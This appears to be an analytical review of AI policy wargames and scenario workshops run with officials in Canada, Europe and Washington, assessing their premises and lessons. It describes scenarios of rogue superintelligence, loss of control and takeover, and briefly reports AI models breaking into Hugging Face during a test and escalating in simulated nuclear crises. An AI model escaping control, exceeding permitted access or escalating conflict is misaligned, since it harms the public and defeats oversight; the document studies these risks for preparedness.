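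Parson thought games were most reliable at producing ideas that no designer would have thought to include, and the AI-built lie detectors are an example. They also show how much a game can depend on a single ruling by the facilitator. If the facilitator had decided that the detectors were wrong one time in ten, the treaty might have collapsed over false accusations. The game gives good reason to think about such detectors, but it doesn't show that they would work.

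The exercise is more loosely linked to the project's policy recommendations. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025) argues that anyone proposing an AI policy should try to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The project thinks many proposals would fail this test. The writer should keep checking whether every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. According to a footnote, the exercise is useful here because each player pursues the goals of an assigned role, so the story is less likely to rely on somebody conveniently ignoring their incentives.

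Having players follow their roles' incentives is an advantage over a story written by one person, who may overlook how a rival would respond, but only if real leaders follow their incentives too. A reader replied to the post that Donald Trump's tariffs and changing export controls seemed to come from ego or whim rather than national interest. A player could also act on a whim, but would then be departing from the instructions that the designers value.

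The clearest policy lesson in *Scenario Scrutiny* came from writing a story in which the United States and China agree to pause before either builds a superhuman coder. While drafting it, the team realised that neither side could check the other's compliance, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. The team went back and added a crash programme to develop verification tools, and this changed its policy priorities.

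The AI Futures Project published its finished recommendation, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. In it, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Semafor describes the proposal as a temporary, cooperative pause in frontier research to allow time for safer development. The announcement does not mention the exercise, but at least one session used a similar premise, in which a cautious US government led the pause, so some of the plan's ideas have been tried in a game. However, that session assumed an unusually competent and worried administration, and getting one may be the hardest part of the plan.

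### Whether players only rehearse the forecast

Sun raised a common criticism of AI 2027 with Kokotajlo. Each step in the story may sound reasonable, but the chance that all of them happen is tiny, and a vivid sequence of events can make readers forget this. Other critics say that the scenario makes disaster look inevitable and hides how much people could still change. The exercise seems open to a similar objection, because its designers choose the starting crisis, the speed of AI progress and the dice for the AI's values, and one of them may run the session. Players may leave convinced that superintelligence is close partly because they have spent four hours in a scenario that assumes it.

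Kokotajlo accepts part of this. He told Sun that the probability of exactly this scenario is extremely small, and that it is his team's best guess among many branching futures. He hopes other people will write scenarios too, so that readers see more of those futures. The project also warns in *Scenario Scrutiny* that anchoring on one story is perhaps the biggest risk of writing it, since people judge an event more likely once they have imagined it in detail. The exercise offers some protection against this, because players see that the same beginning can lead to a pause, a war or a takeover.

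This answers the charge of inevitability better than the charge of rehearsal. The endings vary, but the sessions that players describe all assume rapid progress, so players cannot learn from the game that progress is slower than its designers think. Early sessions also supplied ideas for AI 2027, which then set the premises for later ones. A new group's game may therefore resemble the published story without adding much support to it.

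The project has sought scenarios with different premises from outside authors. It offers $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. It also held a contest, which according to Kokotajlo drew about 15 entries, most of them poor.

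## Exercises with Canadian and European officials

Serving officials certainly took part in two further efforts, because governments helped to organise them. In March 2025 the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a workshop in Ottawa on AI and national security that explicitly covered AGI and superintelligence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, later helped to develop exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. These exercises dealt with criminals misusing a commercial AI model.

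### The workshop in Ottawa

The Privy Council Office partnered with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a 2026 summary of the day by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, puts attendance at about 30, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. Participants met under the Chatham House Rule, so readers can't tell which views came from officials. Staff from Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight office, led two of the discussion groups.

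The hosts were already aware that progress could be sudden. The Privy Council Office's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Inventory* (2023) had warned that unexpected leaps in capability were likely and could lead to "moments of strategic surprise".

The day was a scenario workshop rather than a tabletop exercise. Participants discussed what several futures would mean for national security and what governments should do about them. The futures came from a background paper that participants had received beforehand.

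The paper combined three uncertainties about AI in 2030. Capabilities might stall, plateau, keep advancing fast, accelerate to AGI, or grow exponentially to artificial superintelligence (ASI). People might or might not be able to control the systems reliably. The most advanced AI might belong to many developers, two close rivals, or a single leader. These make 30 combinations (5 × 2 × 3), from which the organisers chose five scenarios.

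| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Who controls it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Slightly better than today's | Many users and developers | Misuse |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced, but short of AGI | Many, mostly reliably | People gradually lose influence over decisions |
| Hypercompetition | ASI | Two or more companies or states | War |
| Hyperpower | ASI | One company or state | Global tyranny |
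| Rogue ASI | ASI | Nobody | Human extinction |

Participants discussed two versions of Hypercompetition, one with rival companies and one with rival states. They also discussed Hyperpower twice, first with the United States as the owner and then with China.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota say they favoured extreme futures because these are harder to handle and people usually neglect them. They left out AGI as a lasting condition because they think anyone who had it could run many copies at high speed and reach ASI almost immediately. This is a substantial assumption, and none of the five scenarios covers the alternative, in which AI stays at human level for several years and officials have time to test it, regulate it and negotiate over it.

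The organisers included a five-year stall to set a lower bound, though they call it highly unrealistic. They also think people are very unlikely to control an ASI built this soon, but they included two scenarios in which people do, because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

### What the groups concluded

The groups gave their assessments in words, without scores or probabilities. Even AI Stall, the mildest future, worried the participants who discussed it. They thought that wider use of existing systems would transform national security even without a technical breakthrough. They expected whole sectors to depend on the same few systems, making those systems attractive targets for an adversary, and feared that security services would adapt too slowly to notice what had changed.

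In Precarious Precipice, participants considered the situation unstable because AGI always seemed one innovation away. They also worried that nobody would remember how to do a job once machines had done it for long enough. Their proposals included licences for developing and deploying AI and an incident reporting system modelled on aviation's.

In the discussions of artificial superintelligence (ASI), participants expected governments to try to nationalise companies that had it. They compared a contest between two states with ASI to the Cold War, and thought either state might attack because it had misjudged the other's strength. When only the United States had ASI, they named nuclear confrontation as the main risk, since a rival might strike before the gap became too wide. One participant suggested that the owner of an ASI might pretend to destroy it under an agreement but keep using it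 in secret.

Some participants called sole Chinese control the worst thing that could possibly happen, and no benefits from it were identified in the discussion. They were more comfortable with American control because the United States was Canada's ally. When asked what would happen if American politics changed the alliance, some answered that Canada should "hope to be on their good side". Yet the recommendations from the American version include diplomatic and economic sanctions on whoever owns the ASI, and Canada would find it very hard to impose these on the United States, its largest trading partner.

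The contrast reflects the participants' view of the two countries more than anything about superintelligence, since the scenario gives its owner the same overwhelming power in both cases. Cass-Beggs and da Mota are less confident that a democratic owner would be safe. They argue that whoever controlled both an ASI and the armed forces might be able to override any constitution, so even citizens of established democracies might be safer if several military powers shared control.

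Participants thought Rogue ASI would unfold faster than governments could make decisions. Like RAND's players in Robot Insurgency, they considered using electromagnetic pulses to destroy electronics, but acknowledged that this would cause mass starvation. Their top priority was preventing such a system through international agreement. They also wanted physical archives, stockpiles and training that would help in other disasters. One participant compared this to wheelchair ramps, which also help people with prams.

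In the closing session, one participant said that the riskiest scenarios were those with ASI in the fewest hands. This remark fits the discussions of Hyperpower and was the closest thing to an overall rating. The participants did not rank all the scenarios against one another or say how likely they thought any of them was.

### Where the five-year warning came from

Cass-Beggs and da Mota's overarching finding is that governments must prepare for a full range of AI futures, including the possible development of AGI or ASI within five years. The range came from the background paper, and the five years very probably did too, since the organisers set every scenario in 2030, five years after the workshop. The organisers note that they could have chosen 2027 or 2035, which would have changed the likelihood of each level of capability.

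In their list of priorities, the participants urged governments to prepare for "a full range of AI national security scenarios" but gave no date. They also agreed that work should start immediately, because many protective measures would help whatever happened. The discussion therefore supports broad and early preparation, but it provides little independent support for the five-year period, which was a premise of the workshop.

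The organisers also argue that even if AGI or ASI had only a 5% chance of arriving within five years, the consequences could be so great that it would be irresponsible to have no plan. An official who doubts short timelines could accept this, as with RAND's argument for contingency plans. But the argument does not settle how much to spend or which freedoms to restrict, and the 5% figure is an illustration rather than an estimate.

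Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that governments may need to implement, as soon as possible, both no-regret actions and the measures that a particular future would require, at what they consider a relatively modest cost. The usual advice is to carry out the first kind and only prepare the second. But some of their measures conflict, so a government could prepare them all but could not easily implement them all in full. For example, their response to AI Stall includes removing regulatory obstacles to rapid adoption, while their response to Precarious Precipice includes international limits on how much of society countries automate.

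The published text also differs from the background paper that participants read in Ottawa. Cass-Beggs and da Mota adapted it to treat 2026 as the present and to cite research that appeared after the workshop. They invited participants to comment on a draft, but say the report does not necessarily reflect all the participants' views.

A commentary on Canadian policy by the Network for Strategic Analysis (2026) already omits these qualifications. According to the commentary, the exercise's conclusion was that governments must prepare now for human-level or superhuman systems within five years. The commentary does not mention the full range of futures, including the one in which AI stalls. A reader could easily take the conclusion for a Canadian government forecast.

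### FlowGPT and its open-weight rival

RAND Europe used RAND's Day After method to develop the European exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Shamir and colleagues published the results in July 2026. The designers drew on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that Yoshua Bengio chairs. Germany, the Netherlands and France had all nominated members of its advisory panel, so the officials could not easily dismiss the evidence as the opinion of one company or campaign group.

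In each of the three sessions, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members, for a total of 45 to 60. The four runs of Robot Insurgency had 17 current and former officials in all. The European results are therefore better evidence of how people in government respond to a crisis, although these officials may not have held posts like the ones they played.

In the first turn, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded the company that developed it, which gives the cabinet some influence over the company. But to act against FlowGPT, ministers would have to admit a failure of oversight and damage a company they had promoted as a national asset.

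In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safety constraints. It is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. The cabinet can still ask FlowGPT's developer to block suspicious customers or tighten its safeguards, but criminals can now switch to the new model, whose developer can't see what they are doing or cut them off. A government that spent the first turn negotiating with the domestic developer therefore loses most of its leverage.

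### Thresholds agreed beforehand

Players had trouble deciding whether they were in a national crisis. Police and cyber agencies deal with online crime every day, and the officials disagreed about how fast and how large the attacks had to be to count as more than an operational problem. Shamir and colleagues report that players spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. The officials concluded that governments need to agree in advance on what turns an AI incident into a national crisis.

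The exercise does not settle what those triggers should be. A trigger based on damage, such as the number of hospitals that have lost their computer systems, would be easier to apply than one based on AI's part in the attacks, which might have to wait for an investigation. But a damage trigger would come late, particularly if criminals can repeat a successful attack quickly. It might be sensible to set a low trigger for bringing ministers together and a higher one for emergency powers, so that ministers could meet without anyone having to declare a national crisis.

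Participants in Ottawa also wanted responses tied to measurable milestones, but their milestones mainly concerned what AI systems can do. A capability trigger could alert a government before anyone is hurt, but only if officials can test the systems and agree on what the results mean. The European trigger is more practical for a crisis already under way. Governments could use both, since tests may reveal a worrying capability months before criminals learn to exploit it.

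Officials also could not tell which systems to protect first, because national agencies had not established how exposed critical infrastructure and government systems were to AI-enabled attacks. They asked that cyber defences be reviewed systematically before a crisis. Their proposals for protecting vulnerable systems ranged from restricting access to the model to simulating attacks on those systems.

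### Independent technical capacity

The cabinet had no reliable way to assess FlowGPT on its own, so it had to rely on what the developer volunteered about the risks, which the developer had obvious reasons to play down. Officials therefore wanted independent technical capacity to evaluate AI and wanted developers to share information with government regularly. Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments could use public funding and procurement as leverage to obtain that information.

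The designers had built this shortage into the scenario, and one of the organisers is a government institute that tests models, so it is unsurprising that players asked for more testing. The request is still convincing because testers would work under different conditions in the two turns. In the first, they need the company's cooperation, while in the second they can download the rival model and examine it without permission. The government can no longer control access at that point, but a good technical team could still tell hospitals and banks what kinds of attack to expect.

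European AI safety institutes may find it harder to get access to models than to hire capable staff. According to *Britain sets AI safety standards*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, France was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, and Germany has since set up its own institute. But in the FlowGPT exercise, the state's leverage comes mostly from its relationship with a domestic company. CEPA's *Europe should blame itself for its Mythos exclusion*, about a model by the American company Anthropic, describes a less favourable position, in which companies can cite European regulation as a reason to restrict access and Washington can cite national security. A European institute might then have no model to test.

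### Warning the public and working with allies

Officials found it more useful to give the most exposed organisations specific, practical information than to issue broad warnings or stay silent. This partly answers the problem in RAND's Cyber Surprise, where players were unsure how much to disclose. Once a hospital knows which systems to disconnect or repair, it can often act without learning how the government discovered the threat. But the government needs to know which organisations are most exposed, and in this exercise the agencies had not identified them.

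Players disagreed about whether to share threat intelligence only with a few trusted countries or more broadly, perhaps even with potential adversaries. A small group can move quickly and keep secrets, but criminals can operate from countries outside it. The officials found international negotiations too slow during the crisis and wanted agreements that governments could activate at short notice. They also saw the crisis as a chance to secure money and political support for lasting preparations, which ministers often find harder to justify when nothing has gone wrong.

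### Discussing AGI with officials who doubt it is close

Many officials would probably have come to an exercise on AGI with doubts. Speakers at the Paris AI summit, held the month before the Ottawa workshop, told delegates from the opening address onward that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* by RUSI, a British defence think tank. One Ottawa participant felt that discussion had moved away from safety since Paris. Some doubts are about forecasting rather than AI. According to Clingendael's *Baseline and trajectory of AI*, a Dutch study that draws on conversations with experts, nobody knows how close the technology is to maturity, which makes prediction impossible and scenario planning very difficult.

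FlowGPT avoids this argument because an official who expects AGI in 2060, or never, can still take seriously a model that helps criminals break into hospitals. The players also don't need to agree on a definition of AGI, which divided RAND's groups in Two Moonshots. They can spend the session on questions they know from their work, such as who declares an emergency and what a minister can demand from a company, and their recommendations are specific as a result.

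The drawback is that officials can leave thinking of advanced AI as a harder version of cybercrime. FlowGPT's rival is only as capable as FlowGPT, so the second turn tests what happens when a technology spreads but not when it improves quickly. A threshold based on disrupted hospitals would give no warning if a system began to act outside its developer's control without causing visible damage. The exercise also would not prepare a cabinet for the questions raised in Ottawa about who should own a superintelligence and whether anyone should build one.

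The organisers' choice need not mean that they dismiss those questions. Afek Shamir, who led the report on the European exercises, had also worked on RAND Europe's *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which finds that awareness of advanced AI is uneven across European governments. It calls for a preparedness plan and proposes an authoritative AGI Preparedness Report, led by someone with exceptional political authority and technical credibility. An exercise on present dangers may be a good way to reach the less aware governments, though somebody would still have to raise AGI with them afterwards.

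The Ottawa workshop had officials consider war, tyranny and loss of control before any of them seemed imminent. Its range of scenarios also accommodated sceptics, since a participant who expected little progress could discuss the AI Stall scenario and still find serious security problems. But three of the five scenarios involve superintelligence by 2030, so a doubtful reader may think the organisers had already made up their minds. The further the groups moved from present AI systems, the less they could use what they knew about government, and some of their proposals became vaguer, such as a "new UN" to govern superintelligence.

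A third turn could combine the two approaches. After dealing with FlowGPT and its open-weight rival, officials could learn that a newer system was doing much of its developer's research and improving faster than their testers could follow. The designers would not have to call the system AGI or ask anyone to accept a date for AGI's arrival. The turn could show whether the thresholds and testing arrangements from the first two turns still worked, and it would give sceptical officials a concrete reason to discuss what to do if they didn't.

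## Exercises in Washington by CSIS, CNAS and the Institute for Security and Technology

On 21 July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a wargame for legislators from two US House committees, one responsible for homeland security and the other for competition with China. Like the FlowGPT exercise for European officials, it rehearsed a crisis in which people use AI to attack others. The wargame covered cyberattacks that use AI, not AGI. A 2025 simulation by the Institute for Security and Technology did include a possible AGI. By early October 2026 neither CSIS nor the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) appeared to have published an exercise on AGI, though CNAS had recommended one.

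### Legislators against Red Kraken

CSIS's *Opening Remarks* (2026), the notice for the event, lists three subjects: cyber threats that use AI, the resilience of critical infrastructure, and what it would mean for homeland security if China obtained "Mythos-level" AI. Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic unveiled in April 2026, is very good at finding weaknesses in software. CSIS webcast the opening statements, but reporters had to leave before play began so that legislators and their staff could speak more freely. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* names three Republicans and two Democrats among the players. Michael McCaul of Texas, a former chairman of the Homeland Security Committee, led them.

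The crisis begins in summer 2027, when China holds a huge military exercise around Taiwan that effectively quarantines the island. American officials cannot tell whether Beijing is applying pressure, imposing a blockade or preparing to invade. Intelligence analysts then suspect that Chinese hackers are targeting the ports, railways and airports that US forces would need to reach the region. Defense One points out that American spy agencies judged earlier in 2026 that China was not planning to invade in 2027. The scenario is consistent with that judgment, because the manoeuvres might be only coercion.

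Legislators played the US government, and an AI agent called Red Kraken played the Chinese government. In *Red Kraken*, CSIS's account of the exercise, Benjamin Jensen and Emily Harding write that the agent's training covered Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The training material was public and also covered American cyber strategy, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026).

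Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten "attack surfaces". Five of the surfaces were parts of ordinary transport: roads, airports, ports, freight railways and the monitoring of shipping. The rest involved AI or the data it depends on: stolen credentials, misinformation, manipulated sensors, logistics software and prompt injection, which means tricking an AI system into following an attacker's instructions. A side won on a surface if it had three more tokens there than its opponent. The game lasted three moves.

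| Move | What the legislators defended | What Red Kraken attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A mixture of transport and AI systems | West Coast ports, which it disrupted for about three to five days |
| 2 | Major transport hubs, but not key commercial services | Ports again, plus logistics software and the IT firms that connect shippers, carriers and terminals |
| 3 | A broad range of targets | Undefended AI software that forecasts demand, schedules cargo and chooses routes |

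By the third move, the agent was targeting the information people use to make decisions, including training data and the steps where a human approves an AI system's output. A port with working cranes can still face days of delays if its software misroutes cargo.

Players also had to consider how closely to work with the companies that run this infrastructure, and whether moving US forces would deter China or escalate the crisis. Jensen and Harding report where the legislators put their tokens but not whether they chose to move the forces, which may have been the hardest decision of the day.

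The rules probably explain part of the result. Game theorists call this kind of contest a Colonel Blotto game, and it greatly favours a player who can see the other side's allocation before choosing. Suppose each side has 20 tokens and Washington puts two on every surface. Beijing then needs five tokens to win one surface, so it can win four by ignoring the other six. CSIS has not said how many tokens the players had or exactly how much the agent could see, but it describes each attack as a response to the American defence. A competent human with the same information would probably have found the undefended software too.

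### What CSIS and the legislators took from it

Jensen and Harding conclude that Beijing could slow an American mobilisation by combining long-term access to networks, selective disruption and false data, while leaving its intentions unclear. It would not need to do permanent damage, because a three-day stoppage at a few terminals could delay trucks, trains and munitions. Senior officials would also lose time trying to work out whether China was sending a signal or starting a war.

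This is plausible, mainly because of evidence from outside the game. US officials say that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government, has spent years inside American infrastructure, apparently to prepare for disruption in a future conflict. CSIS notes that Red Kraken's attacks resembled such operations. But the agent had learned from documented Chinese operations, so the resemblance is expected and is only weak evidence that Beijing would act this way in 2027.

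CSIS wants the government to map the commercial software, cloud services and AI systems that a military mobilisation depends on. It also wants federal contracts to require backups that nobody can alter, tested ways to restore earlier versions of AI models, limits on what AI agents may do, and procedures for carrying on by hand. These measures would also help against ordinary hackers, and most look worth taking whatever happens.

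CSIS endorsed several cybersecurity bills and asked Congress to fund games with AI opponents across the security agencies. It also proposed that legislators test draft bills against an AI opponent, working with nonpartisan think tanks "like CSIS". CSIS has an obvious interest in this advice. War on the Rocks' *Competition is Inevitable, War is Not* (2023) had already made a good case for games in Congress more broadly. Written by two designers whom members of the China committee had asked for a tabletop exercise, it argues that games can help elected officials see which hearings, laws and budgets would matter most. Legislators decide much of what commanders will have to work with when they respond to a port attack.

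The published reactions come from McCaul, who told the trade publication Inside Cybersecurity that Red Kraken was "essentially like a trained AI agent of foreign power", and that he was unsure whether the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security were making full use of such agents. He wanted to explore including cyber weapons in arms sales to allies, and he called Taiwan "ill-prepared" militarily and in cyber defence. His opinion of Taiwan probably didn't come from the exercise, since nobody played Taiwan and the tokens defended American infrastructure.

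Before play began, McCaul said China was three to five months behind the United States in AI. In the statement that the House Committee on Homeland Security released three days later, he said China was "no longer months behind us". The game could not have measured that gap, because its designers assumed from the start that China had AI as capable as Mythos.

### What an AI opponent adds and distorts

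Red Kraken could change its plan in response to the legislators, whereas RAND's players get the same second briefing whatever they choose. An AI opponent can also play the same crisis hundreds of times, with more or less warning or with companies that refuse to cooperate, and the organisers do not need an expert on Chinese strategy for every session. Neither CSIS nor the committee reports more than one game with the legislators, so the July exercise did not use this ability to replay the crisis.

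CSIS goes further and says that the game demonstrated how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing. To support this claim, CSIS would need something to compare the agent with, such as a team of China specialists playing the same three moves, or a set of real Chinese decisions left out of the training material. Documented operations are also a biased sample, because they include only those that somebody discovered. An agent that learns from them may underestimate how well China can hide its operations, and public doctrine may not show how Chinese leaders would behave when frightened.

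An AI system may also be too aggressive. The Irregular Warfare Center, a US Defense Department body, describes a test of three AI models in simulated nuclear crises. Under acute pressure, none of them ever chose to withdraw, accommodate the other side or de-escalate. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a simulated border crisis in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries, and concludes that nobody yet knows what causes AI escalation. If designers cannot explain why an AI player escalates, they cannot tell whether an attack in the game reflects the rival's strategy or a quirk of the model.

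This matters less for Red Kraken than it would for a nuclear game, because the token rules seem to have let the agent decide little besides where to attack. But the rules also left little room for restraint, which American intelligence agencies consider a real possibility in Beijing. Legislators could learn where they were vulnerable, but not whether an offer to talk would have stopped the next attack.

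Replacing human players with AI agents also loses information about human judgement. An essay in the defence magazine War on the Rocks calls wargame data "fundamentally, human data", because players bring professional instincts and attitudes to risk that they might not mention in an interview. After a game, a former diplomat who played Beijing can explain why a threat seemed insulting. An AI agent can also explain its move, but organisers have no good way to tell whether it has given the real reason.

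### An earlier CSIS experiment on AI and escalation

The CSIS Futures Lab had already run a more controlled study of AI in a crisis, *Algorithmic Stability*. In early 2023 it held two tabletop exercises with 29 players, who all had at least ten years of national security experience. The players advised a fictional nuclear power, Green State, whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear rival, Purple State. The designers had secretly fixed Purple State's moves in advance so that every player would face the same escalation.

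The organisers assigned players at random to two groups. Only one group knew how far Purple State had built AI into its military and intelligence systems. Everything else was the same. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24. Purple State then made a limited strike on Green State's ally, and in the third round it hit targets in both countries, including parts of Green State's nuclear forces. Players chose military responses and rated the risk of nuclear escalation from one to six.

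CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups in overall strategy or estimates of nuclear risk. In the third round, however, players who knew about Purple State's AI favoured limited strikes, while those unaware of it favoured a stronger conventional attack, which they hoped would end the fighting. CSIS concludes that governments should learn how much rivals rely on AI and discuss rules against attacking the systems a nuclear power uses to process information and make decisions.

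The advice about intelligence fits the third-round result. But CSIS also says its findings contradict the view that AI makes escalation more likely, which the experiment cannot show. Purple State had AI in both versions, so the comparison tested the effect of uncertainty about a rival's AI, not the effect of AI itself. With only 29 players, it could also have missed a real difference. The researchers acknowledge that they need more players and a version in which the rival has no AI.

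The AI in this experiment helps people analyse information and plan, but humans still make the decisions. CSIS tells the national security community to "stop worrying about Skynet", the fictional AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. The experiment gives no evidence about how officials would respond to AGI.

### A possible accident and a possible AGI

On 8 April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit research group, ran a simulation at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington on emerging technologies. The symposium brought together people from government, industry, universities and think tanks. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) says that participants first studied its research on malicious use, system failures and cybersecurity, then played US bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign actors including China.

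The crisis opened with ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI laboratory might have lost control of a system. Later developments included signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and the possibility that China had discovered AGI. Players had to decide how far to trust the intelligence, what response would be proportionate, how to contain the danger and what the law allowed.

Each new piece of information makes the earlier ones harder to interpret. If the laboratory has had an accident, its government might want to warn other countries quickly and ask for help. But foreign interference could mean that the accident was sabotage, and a warning might then tell the saboteur how well the attack had worked. Washington might see a Chinese AGI as a reason to keep its own laboratory running, even though the evidence of an accident was a reason to shut it down.

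The institute's players had to act on incomplete information, while RAND's Robot Insurgency, which started the same spring, removes much of this doubt in its second turn. The institute also included players for China, so someone in the room could react to an American accusation.

One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these contingencies. He also thought it seemed impossible to write one that covered them all, which is a useful objection to the playbooks that RAND's players keep requesting. A plan for every combination of accident, sabotage and Chinese breakthrough would be enormous and might still not match the real crisis. Governments could instead plan the steps common to most scenarios, such as who may enter a laboratory, who examines its systems and who calls Beijing.

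The institute concludes that current methods of crisis response "may not be equipped" for the speed and ambiguity of threats from AI. The claim is cautious, but the institute's public account offers little support for it. The account does not say how many people played, when the crisis was set or what any team decided, and Huang's comment is one person's view. The institute said it would use the results in its research on loss of control and human oversight, which the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation was funding.

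### CNAS recommends an exercise on AGI

CNAS has long run wargames with Congress. On 19 April 2023, its Gaming Lab and Defense Program ran one for members of the House China committee on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The Taipei Times (2023) reports that the members played presidential advisers and studied maps while, in the game, China imposed a de facto blockade. The game dealt with diplomatic, military and economic tools, not AI.

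CNAS's main work on AGI is Jacob Stokes's report *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). Stokes assumes that AGI exists or is imminent, without judging whether or when it will arrive. An earlier CNAS commentary (2025) also leaves that question open, saying that no one knows whether AGI is possible. Stokes bases his findings on what he calls "informed speculation" rather than a game, drawing on the history of US-China competition and on international relations.

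Stokes considers five ways in which AGI might change the balance of power:

- faster economic growth;
- influence over the world's information;
- new military capabilities;
- a large-scale loss of control;
- political effects that follow from the technology.

He argues that a country with AGI would not automatically dominate, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth or military strength at an acceptable cost, and might fail. He also thinks China's AI community is less focused on AGI than Silicon Valley, although AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing.

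He recommends that policymakers use an exercise to work out when and how Washington might step in to keep China from building AGI. According to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, he wants agencies to determine what intelligence would justify increasingly aggressive measures, from espionage to bombing data centres, which he calls the most dangerous option. RAND's Breakwater game already deals with similar questions.

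Designers of such an exercise would have to choose its premises carefully. If they tell players that the first country with AGI will dominate the world, they give them a strong reason to attack, whatever the players would have concluded for themselves. Stokes's own argument suggests leaving the value of AGI uncertain. He divides the competition into four phases, from both countries pursuing AGI to both having it, but warns that the phases may be hard to tell apart if nobody can observe when a country succeeds. Designers could reproduce this uncertainty by giving players conflicting reports about how close China is to AGI and asking what evidence they would need before they sent bombers. Critics in the press have argued that fear of a technology that may never exist could become an excuse for preparing a war.

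Another CNAS report, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, November 2025), recommends regular tabletop exercises that bring government, companies and nonprofits together, so that the people who would respond to an AI incident know one another beforehand. It also recommends contingency plans that would let the government change policy quickly. Both measures would be useful even without AGI, if AI systems already in use failed.

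### What the label "AI wargame" covers

All three of the exercises below could appear in a list of AI wargames held in Washington, but AI does something different in each.

| Exercise | Players | What AI does | AGI in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, early 2023 | 29 national security professionals | Helps a rival's military analyse information | No |
| Institute for Security and Technology, April 2025 | Symposium participants | May have escaped a laboratory's control | Possibly, in China |
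| CSIS, July 2026 | House members and staff | Serves as a weapon and a target, and also plays China | No |

Jensen and Harding begin their account of Red Kraken with an incident from the same month, in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI had not intended this. In the game, however, every attack serves Beijing, and legislators never have to ask whether anyone controls the AI. RAND's Cyber Surprise also involves Chinese cyberattacks and a threat to Taiwan, but its players could not rule out that the AI was acting outside its operators' control, as Faster, Please!'s *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* explains.

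The difference affects what a government would learn from each game. Players in Robot Insurgency wanted to treat China in opposite ways depending on whether China or a rogue AI was behind the attack. The legislators who played against Red Kraken practised dividing limited defences between ports and software, but had no reason in the game to discuss how they would recognise a loss of control or test a company's claim to have built AGI.

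## The timelines the exercises assume

Designers who tell players that AGI has arrived or is close also decide how long the government has had to prepare and how quickly AI will improve from there. These assumptions can affect what players ask for as much as the plot does. Players with a week to act want a way to shut the AI down and a working phone line to Beijing, while players with ten years might want a treaty. The table compares the exercises in which AGI, or an AI system outside human control, is at least possible.

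| Exercise | Scenario date | AGI's arrival | How fast AI then improves | What players may dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, Robot Insurgency | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Unspecified; uncontrolled AI agents are a given in the second turn | Agents spread worldwide within a week | Who attacked, until the second turn settles it |
| RAND, Two Moonshots | 12 to 18 months after each session | Claimed by a US company; China aims for it within 12 months | Left to the players' judgment | Whether the claims are true and what they mean |
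| Intelligence Rising | Two-year turns, usually covering 10 to 14 years | Open; depends on research and dice | Follows a fixed technology tree | Whether to pause, but not the order of discoveries |
| AI Futures Project | From April 2027 | Given, unless players stop it | Superhuman coder to superintelligence within months | Whether to pause, but not the default pace |
| Ottawa workshop | 2030 | Varies from no progress to superintelligence | From a stall to exponential growth | Little within a scenario, but there are five |
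| Institute for Security and Technology | Unstated | Possible, in China | Open | How far to trust the intelligence |

The Ottawa workshop is the only exercise that includes a future in which AI barely improves, and only Intelligence Rising lets a government play through a decade of progress before AGI arrives. Players in Two Moonshots have the most freedom to argue about timing, and they did argue about it.

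### RAND's 12-to-18-month rule

RAND sets its Day After games 12 to 18 months ahead. Smith and colleagues explain that AI is improving so rapidly that they wanted to explore what a crisis might look like soon. The organisers tell players to assume that whatever is true in the current year stays true unless the scenario specifies a change. Technology, geopolitics, national politics and foreign relations have therefore not changed much, and the weaknesses known today are about as serious as before.

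This suits a two-hour session without preparation, because officials can rely on what they know about their departments and nobody has to learn an invented history. But the instruction is hard to reconcile with the reason for the near date. If AI improves fast enough to make a crisis within 18 months worth rehearsing, technology is one of the things most likely to have changed by then. The scenario introduces a dangerous new system, while hospitals, banks and security agencies presumably still use the AI they had on the day of the session. Newer AI might help them defend themselves, or it might give an attacker more systems to take over. The exercise leaves out both possibilities unless the designers write them in.

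Robot Insurgency was set even sooner than the rule requires. Smith and colleagues published their report on 22 October 2025, at about the time the scenario was supposed to happen.

### Whether a near date starts to look like a forecast

An exercise can assume a date for AGI's arrival without predicting it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota ask readers to set aside what is most likely and consider "What if they occurred?"

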